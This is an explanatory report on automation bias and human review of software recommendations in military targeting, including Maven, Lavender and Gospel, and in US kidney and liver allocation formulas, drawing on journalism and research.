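# Human review of machine recommendations in military targeting and organ allocation

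## Automation bias, and why targeting and transplants are compared

Human review of machine recommendations means that a person accepts or rejects what software proposes before anyone acts on it. Armed forces use such software, called decision-support systems, to find and list targets, and transplant services use it to rank the patients who could receive a donated organ. The reviewer may be a commander, an analyst or a transplant surgeon. Human review makes sense only if reviewers catch a fair share of the software's mistakes without rejecting much of its good advice. Since the early 1990s, researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence that people often fail at this, most of it under the name of automation bias.

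On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance footage, detected a van that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, as Shabibi reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm labourers driving home. The Pentagon says they were enemy combatants who ignored warning shots. Its own file, obtained by NPR for *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), records that troops first saw the van at 11:26 p.m. and fired warning shots at 11:27. The driver had perhaps two or three seconds to react. Shabibi mentions no recommendation to strike,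 so the software's role was limited to drawing attention to the van. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, also combines intelligence, lists targets and proposes how to strike them.

A kidney offer in the United States begins when staff at an organ procurement organisation enter the donor's details into a national computer system. The system produces a match run, the ranked list of compatible patients to whom the organ is offered in turn. Hospitals with patients on the list must then accept or decline, as Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*. Sharif (2022) reports in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* that the person deciding is often working out of hours and knows little about the donor. The choice is between a kidney that may fail and a longer wait for the patient. The surgeon can decline the kidney but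 cannot change the order of the list, which is set by policy.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so despite contrary instrument readings, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to respond to a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, gives the example of a novice who notices a patient slowly getting worse but puts off telling anyone because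 the system has flagged nothing.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), writing about healthcare, describe it as the operator assuming that the system is running smoothly and no longer monitoring it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. The car had not given him bad advice, but he had stopped paying attention and would have been slow to notice if it had.

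Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: a person rejects machine advice that is correct, or more reliable than their own judgment. In the standard example, a set of 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it even though it outperformed human judgment. Neither tendency is universal. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes in its survey of the research that people's reactions vary with the task and their expertise.

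Refusing to use a machine can also reflect sound judgment rather than aversion. The special operators in Somalia who received Maven's first software in 2017 found it useless and disconnected it. Its early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, so their decision seems reasonable. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. How much a reviewer should rely on a detector with a given accuracy depends on what they will do with its output. One that is wrong half the time may be reliable enough to justify a second look at the screen but far too unreliable to justify firing.

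### Failing to look, and deferring after looking

Psychologists have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people use the machine's output to avoid the work of checking, and the other is that they trust the machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, build on both to distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. A reviewer with the weak form does not look for contrary evidence that is within reach, while a reviewer with the strong form knows of the contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway.

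Medical students in a simulated prescribing task showed the weak form. They made more errors when the software's advice was wrong, partly because they checked less information. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

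One objection is that an expert who feels unsure and defers to a machine they know to be good is being sensible, not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well placed depends on how reliable the machine actually is, not on how confident the reviewer feels. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a scoring system about a gig worker, despite knowing that the system was built on data with few gig workers. That is a convincing case of misplaced trust, because the officer has a specific reason to doubt that output. The pathology figures are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. Even a sensible policy of deferring will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the 38 bad switches show little unless they are compared with the 29 good ones, and a difference of nine could easily be chance.

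Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, and argue that strong bias also compromises the reviewer's agency. Suppose that software marks a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees irregular edges and a history of smoking, concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, and discharges the patient anyway because the software is supposed to be more reliable. The radiologist has acted against their own belief, and on one common account of autonomy such an action is not self-governed. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument covers only reviewers who are confident in their own view. They argue that a hesitant reviewer who keeps deferring after the machine's errors have become a pattern, and trusts it no less, is failing to exercise the capacity to revise beliefs. They also blame institutions. When an organisation demands a long justification for every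 departure from the machine's recommendation, its reviewers gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that a person is kept in a lethal decision because someone has a duty to weigh the reasons for and against killing the particular people targeted. A reviewer who saw evidence against a strike, but approved it because the system is usually right, has given no reason for killing those people. They consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon.

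That goes too far if the machine is the better judge of such cases, since its record is then a good reason to defer, and sometimes the best one available. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The distinction still matters to anyone setting up a review, because prompting people to look at more evidence addresses only the weak form. Reviewers who have looked at the evidence and still defer need to learn where the machine tends to fail, or need permission to act on what they saw.

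Both forms require that the reviewer could have used the contrary evidence. Israeli analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some of the targets that the Lavender system listed in Gaza. Where the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The broader definition, reliance beyond what accuracy warrants, would cover those analysts too. Under either definition, teaching them about trust would not have given them more time.

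### Four outcomes, and what counts as meaningful review

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. Silence from the machine counts here as advice to do nothing.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful refusal (algorithm aversion, if it is a habit) |
| **Machine is wrong** | Commission error, or omission error if the machine was silent | Correct refusal: the review stops an error |

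Review improves on the machine only when the reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation (bottom right cell), and it does damage when the reviewer rejects a right one (top right cell). In an invented case, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is 12.5%, but fewer than a quarter of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Someone who rejected 125 recommendations at random would have the same override rate and stop about six errors.

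Meaningful review is therefore review by someone with independent information, time, competence and authority to refuse, whose refusals fall mainly on the machine's errors. An organisation can arrange the first four conditions in advance, but it has to measure where the refusals fall. The standard is demanding when the machine is good: a reviewer who catches 30 of the 50 errors must wrongly refuse fewer than 30 of the 950 sound recommendations, or about 3%. Whether 30 catches are worth 95 wrongful refusals is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

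### How the two fields differ

Those harms, and the pressures on the reviewer, differ greatly between targeting and transplantation. This is the main reason to study the two fields together, because an arrangement that works in one may fail in the other.

Commanders can have very little time, as at Barisha. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of US Central Command has said that AI helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were working in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, also cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI may not be the reason for the pace. Transplant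 teams usually have longer, but the organ deteriorates while they decide. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* (Berry, Görgülü and colleagues, 2025) links repeated refusals to long delays and unused kidneys.

Feedback is poor in both fields, on strikes in the military and on refused organs in transplantation. The military assessment of the Barisha strike dismissed the claim of civilian harm, and NPR found no sign that investigators had visited the site or contacted the survivor. The Pentagon never released the results of a second review, and its inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was still unpublished in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A commander can therefore make a fatal mistake and never learn of it. Transplant surgeons do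 learn what became of the organs they accepted, because hospitals investigate early deaths after surgery. Refusals have had far less scrutiny, as Sharif complains. About 30% of US kidney candidates for whom a hospital had declined at least one offer later died or left the waiting list. Some of those kidneys were surely worth refusing, so the figure does not measure the harm caused by refusals, but it does show that refusing an offer carries risk for the patient. US regulators approved measures of offer acceptance and of deaths before transplant only in December 2021.

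An enemy has good reason to deceive targeting software, for example by making a missile launcher look like a lorry, and to reuse whatever deception worked before. Errors in a donor's record, by contrast, are accidents. A machine's past accuracy is therefore a less reliable guide to its next recommendation in targeting than in organ allocation.

Transplants and targeting also differ in what is scarce. Britain performs around 2,500 kidney transplants from deceased donors a year and has around 5,000 people waiting, according to *Predicting graft and patient outcomes following kidney transplantation*, so somebody misses a transplant whenever a usable organ is wasted. Targets are not scarce in this way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.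 The scarce resource in targeting is the attention of the people who must check the targets.

A wrong strike harms people who had no part in the decision and can seldom complain to anyone who made it. Wrongly holding fire may harm the commander's own soldiers. At Barisha, some of them were a few hundred metres up the road from the van. A surgeon who accepts a bad kidney harms a patient who agreed to the operation, and may face an inquiry. If the surgeon refuses a good one, the patient waits longer and may never know why.

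One would therefore expect reviewers to accept too many recommendations in targeting and refuse too many in transplantation. The limited evidence loosely fits this expectation. Kraus reports that one officer described approving Maven's conclusions with the words "Accept. Accept. Accept.", while Martinez and colleagues counted about 105 declined kidney offers for every accepted one. Neither fact is conclusive, since the officer's targets may have been sound and many of the declined kidneys may have been poorly suited to the patient.

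### Fixed formulas and learned models

Most organ allocation uses fixed statistical formulas and policy rules, not learned AI. People decide in advance how much each characteristic of donor and patient counts, and the same inputs give the same ranking until someone revises the policy. Maven's detectors, by contrast, learned from thousands of hours of drone footage. *The evolving field of nephrology* describes learned methods for allocating organs as largely still proposals. Martinez and colleagues trained models to predict which kidney offers hospitals would accept. The best reached an average precision of 0.094, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers judged such models unready for clinical use.

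People still defer to formulas. The pilots of 1992 were following an automated checklist. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system with no AI in it led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 British sub-postmasters, because those in charge found it easier to believe in mass embezzlement than in a software fault. Saadeh and colleagues argue that decision support becomes decision substitution when no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available. They mean complex, opaque algorithms, but a surgeon woken at night will not recompute a formula's score either. A fixed formula does have the advantage that experts can take their time examining it before anyone relies on it. If they miss a mistake, it recurs for every patient with the same characteristics, and a surgeon who sees only a few of those patients will find it hard to notice.

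## Where people decide on the way from data to a strike

People make most of the decisions behind a strike in a planned campaign before a commander approves it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relies on the journalist Shashank Joshi's account of this process in the US military, which begins when the commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units that will attack. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but software now helps with most of this work.

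### From surveillance to damage assessment

The process begins with collecting intelligence. The Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other material into one picture of the battlefield, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). People still decide what the software should look for. The Israeli army trained an algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, according to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished in the NZ Herald. Such a search will miss a rocket hidden under another fabric. A former officer said that the army's tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the Israeli software could not distinguish those conversations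 from ones about fruit.

Next, somebody adds a site or a person to a database of possible targets. Maven suggests candidates by comparing classified military databases with open sources, which may include social media. People decide how much evidence an entry needs and when it is out of date. The strike on the school in Minab apparently followed from an entry that nobody had updated. Under Israel's older procedure, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the army's "target bank".

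Nomination means putting a target forward for attack. A Maven user can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. The user chooses the criteria and then chooses from the list. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns that a commander may approve the only option on the screen because the software has filtered out the rest. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

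Talbert describes a training exercise in which software watching a hotel's cameras lost a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software gave the feed that showed this a low priority because other feeds had more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. Talbert accepts that one exercise proves little, but it shows why training the approver to be more sceptical would not be enough, because the approver would never have seen the footage and could not have caught the omission error.

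Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. It is probably the best opportunity to catch the software's mistakes, because the analyst can still go back to the evidence. The Washington Post reports that vetting in Gaza took between three minutes and five hours per target. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish the findings of algorithms from those of human sources, so they could not single out the algorithms' findings for more caution. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference.

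Legal and collateral-damage review considers whether the target is lawful, how many civilians the strike may harm, and whether the military gain justifies that harm. Maven proposes munitions and directions of attack. Israeli software estimates the number of civilians from drone images and phone signals. One soldier described to the Post a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, for which analysts used a very simple formula:

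estimated occupancy = people detected through their phones ÷ people thought to live in the district

The program showed a green light when the estimated share of residents remaining in a district was 25% or less, and the case could then go to a commander, who decided whether to bomb. If 400 of a district's 1,000 residents remained but only half of them had a working phone, the estimate would be 20% and the light would be green, although the true figure was 40%. The formula also averaged over the whole district, so a full building in a mostly empty district would get a green light too.

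Some errors push the estimate the other way. Human Rights Watch (2024) found data that the Israeli army had apparently put online by mistake. The population figures in the data were consistent with a ten-year-old census. If the software used those figures, it understated how many people lived in each district and overstated how many had stayed. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the data was for.

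A commander asked to approve a target can accept it, refuse it or ask for more information. Maven lets the commander choose a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen, and suggests which unit is best placed to carry out the strike. The Israeli army requires an officer to sign off on recommendations from its data-processing systems. Neither arrangement specifies how much evidence the person approving has to look at.

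After a target is approved, people still have decisions to make about the strike and the damage assessment. Because people move, someone must decide whether to check again that the target is still there and that no civilians are present. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. People then have to decide whether a site that is still standing needs another strike. They may also need to ask whether it was a proper target at all, which a damage report does not show.

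### How Maven grew

Project Maven began in 2017 as image-recognition software for finding possible militant hideouts in drone footage from the Middle East. Google developed the early system but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to working for the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and added more sources of data, then eventually tools for choosing weapons and assessing damage.

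*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. But a team of 20 also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

In May 2024 a five-year contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of the system late that year. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list and rank targets, but Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps people use Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. Maven could already combine data and assess damage without a language model, which supports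 Defense One's view. Both accounts can be true if a commander types a request to Claude and other components find the targets. Even then, Claude could change which targets the commander sees by misreading the request.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a status that brings longer-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year. The ceiling on its contract had already risen above $1 billion. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine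 Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Palantir still supplies Maven, but the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's language model in it. It barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but in August a federal court permanently blocked that label (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*). The Pentagon still planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October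 Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had already happened, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Reviewers may still have to adjust, because a new model can make different mistakes from the old one.

### Gospel and Lavender

Much more detail has emerged about how reviewers worked in Israel's war in Gaza, although most of it comes from unnamed soldiers. The army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while its Lavender system marks people. Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite footage and social networks. An analyst vets its recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that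 the machine generated 100 a day.

Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Human Rights Watch believes that it uses positive-unlabelled learning. The algorithm receives data on people whom the army believes to be militants, and unlabelled data on everyone else. It identifies characteristics that the suspected militants share, then scores other people by how closely they match. Belonging to a chat group with a known militant can raise a score, and so can frequent changes of phone or address, though someone displaced by the war may well change both for innocent reasons.

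This explanation relies partly on a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. The source warned this would make Lavender more likely to mark other civilians with similar communication patterns.

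The most serious claims come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Four of them said that Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone.

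A random sample of several hundred people can measure an error rate to within a few percentage points if the checkers can tell who really belongs to Hamas. If they defined membership as loosely as the training data did, the true error rate was higher than 10%. Lavender's total of 37,000 also exceeds the pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members of Hamas's military wing, reported in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, so the difference is not the number of mistakes.

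One officer, whom +972 calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man. The armed groups have no women, so the army assumed that any woman Lavender marked was an error. The check could not catch a man marked by mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

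Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in wartime junior militants were not worth an analyst's time, even if that meant some mistaken attacks. Grief can distort judgment too, so B.'s argument is a reasonable one for consulting the machine, but a poor one for dropping the check on the evidence, which an analyst could have made while also using the machine's score.

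### What the army denies, and what the evidence supports

The Israeli army rejected much of this account. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that the army uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also says that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

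The army's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's presentation, which described using machine learning to find "new terrorists". The army had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a New Yorker article in the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army and the officers also disagree about review, but both accounts could be accurate, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did.

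The Post's later investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports parts of +972's account but describes a less uniform practice. A rule had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and two people said the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male.

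Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude, in a footnote citing the Post, that the early reports of analysts having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence that not every review took seconds. But the Post also reported attacks with no corroboration, or with only a check of the target's sex, which suggests that some reviews were as cursory as B. described.

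Outsiders cannot determine how common such reviews were. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims of +972's unnamed sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge those claims without access to the army's systems. The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for each.

| Claim | Support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Software speeds up the production of targets | Army statements, including a press release crediting Gospel with helping to bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023 | Agreed |
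| Lavender scores people as likely militants | Unnamed sources for +972 Magazine and the Post; the Unit 8200 presentation describes a similar tool | Disputed, but well supported |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Disputed; testimony only |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | Unnamed officers' account of an internal check | Testimony only |
| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer; the Post's sources describe similarly thin checks | Disputed; plausible for some units and periods |
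| A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a marked person enters a home | Unnamed officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function | Function confirmed, extent of use unknown |
| The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two unnamed officers; soldiers' testimonies to the group Breaking the Silence | Disputed; the army says it assesses each strike individually |

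### Choices that come before the approval

If the officers' accounts are broadly right, several decisions made before anyone looked at a particular name had more effect than the 20-second review. One was about who counted as a target. In earlier wars, according to +972's sources, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts could examine the few dozen names individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, which increased the number of possible targets to tens of thousands.

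The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre in the early days of the war. If all of them had done nothing but vet the 37,000 names, they would have needed about six hours at three minutes per name, or about 77 eight-hour shifts at five hours per name. They could not have vetted the whole list thoroughly, but they could have spent three minutes on each name, even with their other work, so the length of the list does not fully explain a 20-second check.

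Officers also chose Lavender's threshold, the score at which it marked someone as a potential target. B. said that on days when targets ran short, superiors shouted for more and "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold added people who looked less like known militants, and at times the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% accuracy figure came from a sample taken at a particular time, and was probably too high for names added under a lower threshold. A reviewer who only checked the target's sex could not have noticed the change.

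The number of civilian deaths that the army would tolerate also directly affected which strikes went ahead. B. said that the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week of the war, then fell to five, and later rose again. With a limit of five, officers often could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. A higher limit alone could allow the same strike. By contrast, a general quoted by +972 said that in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

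A strict limit set in advance can protect civilians from a commander who is angry or in a hurry, and people can think about it more carefully than about a target that may disappear within minutes. But lawyers who spoke to The Guardian objected to fixed allowances because 15 deaths might be proportionate in one strike and clearly disproportionate in another. The Israeli army denies that it decided proportionality by category. A fixed allowance also leaves the reviewer little to decide. If the score is high enough, the target is male and the estimated deaths are within the limit, an officer who follows the rules approves the strike. Slower or more attentive officers would still approve it unless they were also allowed to question the score or the limit.

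These earlier decisions did not always receive more scrutiny than the approvals. One of +972's sources recalled adding about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The source later considered this a serious decision to make without senior officers. Anyone judging such a review therefore needs a record of who changed the threshold, the required corroboration or the casualty limit, when, and why, as well as a record of the approvals.

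## Where people decide on the way from a donor to a patient

In the United States, 56 organ procurement organisations recover kidneys from deceased donors and look for hospitals to take them. They use the computer system of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the allocation rules. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the network.

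About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). The computer system scores each donated kidney before it produces the match run. A patient's place on the match run depends mainly on how long they have waited. Children, patients near the donor, and patients whose immune systems would attack most kidneys get extra priority. The kidney stays in cold storage until a hospital accepts it for a patient on the match run or it is no longer fit to use.

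People make decisions at three points. A committee decides how much each characteristic counts in the ranking, a surgeon accepts or declines each offer, and the procurement organisation may skip patients on the list to place the kidney with someone further down.

### What the kidney's score measures

The Kidney Donor Profile Index, or KDPI, runs from 0% to 100%. A kidney with a KDPI of 70% is, by the formula's estimate, riskier than 70% of the kidneys recovered in a reference year, so a kidney with a higher score will probably fail sooner. The formula uses facts about the donor, such as age and diabetes, but not biopsy results or damage to the organ, which surgeons also consider. The score affects which patients come first on the match run. A hospital can receive an offer of a kidney with a score above 85% only for patients who have already agreed in writing to consider such kidneys (Pollack,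 Daillak and colleagues, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

In October 2024 the OPTN changed the formula so that it no longer includes whether the donor was Black or had hepatitis C. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that in the following year, the number of kidneys in the best band (0–20%) rose by 144% for Black donors and by 989% for donors with hepatitis C. The share of kidneys that hospitals used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% for Black donors and from 70.1% to 72.1% for other donors.

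Use of Black donors' kidneys rose overall but fell within most KDPI bands. This can happen without any surgeon becoming more reluctant. Suppose surgeons had been using 80% of the kidneys in a band, and they use 60% of those that move into it from a worse band. The band's average falls, even though the kidneys that moved may be used more often than before. He and colleagues attribute most of the overall increase to this movement between bands, which sent the kidneys to a different queue of patients. Surgeons may also have found the lower number less off-putting. Either way, changing the formula seems to have changed what people did with similar organs.

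### How a formula turns blood tests into a rank

The arithmetic of ranking is easier to follow for livers. In 2002 the United States began ranking most adults who needed a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates the risk of dying within three months. The original score used three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. With ln standing for the natural logarithm, the formula was:

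MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

For a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5, the score is 4.15 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43, or about 21. A second patient with the same INR, twice the bilirubin (6) and a normal creatinine of 1 has a score of 6.77 + 6.58 + 0 + 6.43, or about 20, and so ranks lower despite the worse bilirubin.

Because of the logarithms, each doubling of a test result adds a fixed number of points: 2.6 for bilirubin, 6.6 for creatinine and 7.8 for INR. Statisticians estimated these weights from records of which patients died, but putting the sickest patients first was a choice that did not follow from the data. Britain chose instead to rank liver patients by the survival they would gain from a transplant.

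The United States has replaced the formula twice. A 2016 version added the level of sodium in the blood. Since July 2023 hospitals have used MELD 3.0, which also includes the patient's sex and the level of albumin, a blood protein. The older formulas tended to rank women too low because women usually have less muscle than men, and so less creatinine for the same degree of kidney damage.

### The committee that sets the weights

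A new kidney rule normally starts with the OPTN's kidney committee. *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019) describes one such change, which removed old territorial boundaries from the ranking. The committee drafted the proposal, put it out for public comment, responded to the comments and sent the proposal to the board. The new system, which ranks patients partly by distance from the donor, began in 2021.

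A dispute over lungs in late 2025 suggests that this stage, which is meant to be unhurried, is sometimes rushed. Lung patients receive a composite score, and "placement efficiency", roughly how easily the organ can reach the patient, made up 10% of it. After a directive to reduce out-of-sequence allocation, the lung committee held an extra meeting in November to consider changing that weight. A deadline limited how much modelling the committee could do, according to OPTN (2025). By January the network was putting an emergency lung policy into effect (OPTN, 2026).

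The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) then complained that someone appeared to have overridden the committee's unanimous recommendations. It also argued that the problem had largely resolved itself. HRSA's own figures showed that out-of-sequence placement of lungs had fallen almost to where it was before the current scoring system, so the foundation had reason to question the urgency.

Deciding which characteristics should count is a moral question, and some researchers have proposed training software on the public's answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, recruited through an online research panel, to see whether people's reasoning would fit such a model. Participants did not need experience of kidney disease. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing allocation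 rules and said which characteristics should matter.

The participants then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons. Each profile gave the years of life the patient would gain, years on the waiting list, number of dependants, level of obesity, past serious crimes and expected weekly working hours. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. The participants in this study also split over these pairs, 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

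Almost everyone raised age without prompting, and most cared about life expectancy and time on the waiting list. Most dismissed working hours, and almost all ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They disagreed about dependants, criminal records, smoking and drinking. Some wanted to know about a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should be held responsible for their past conduct.

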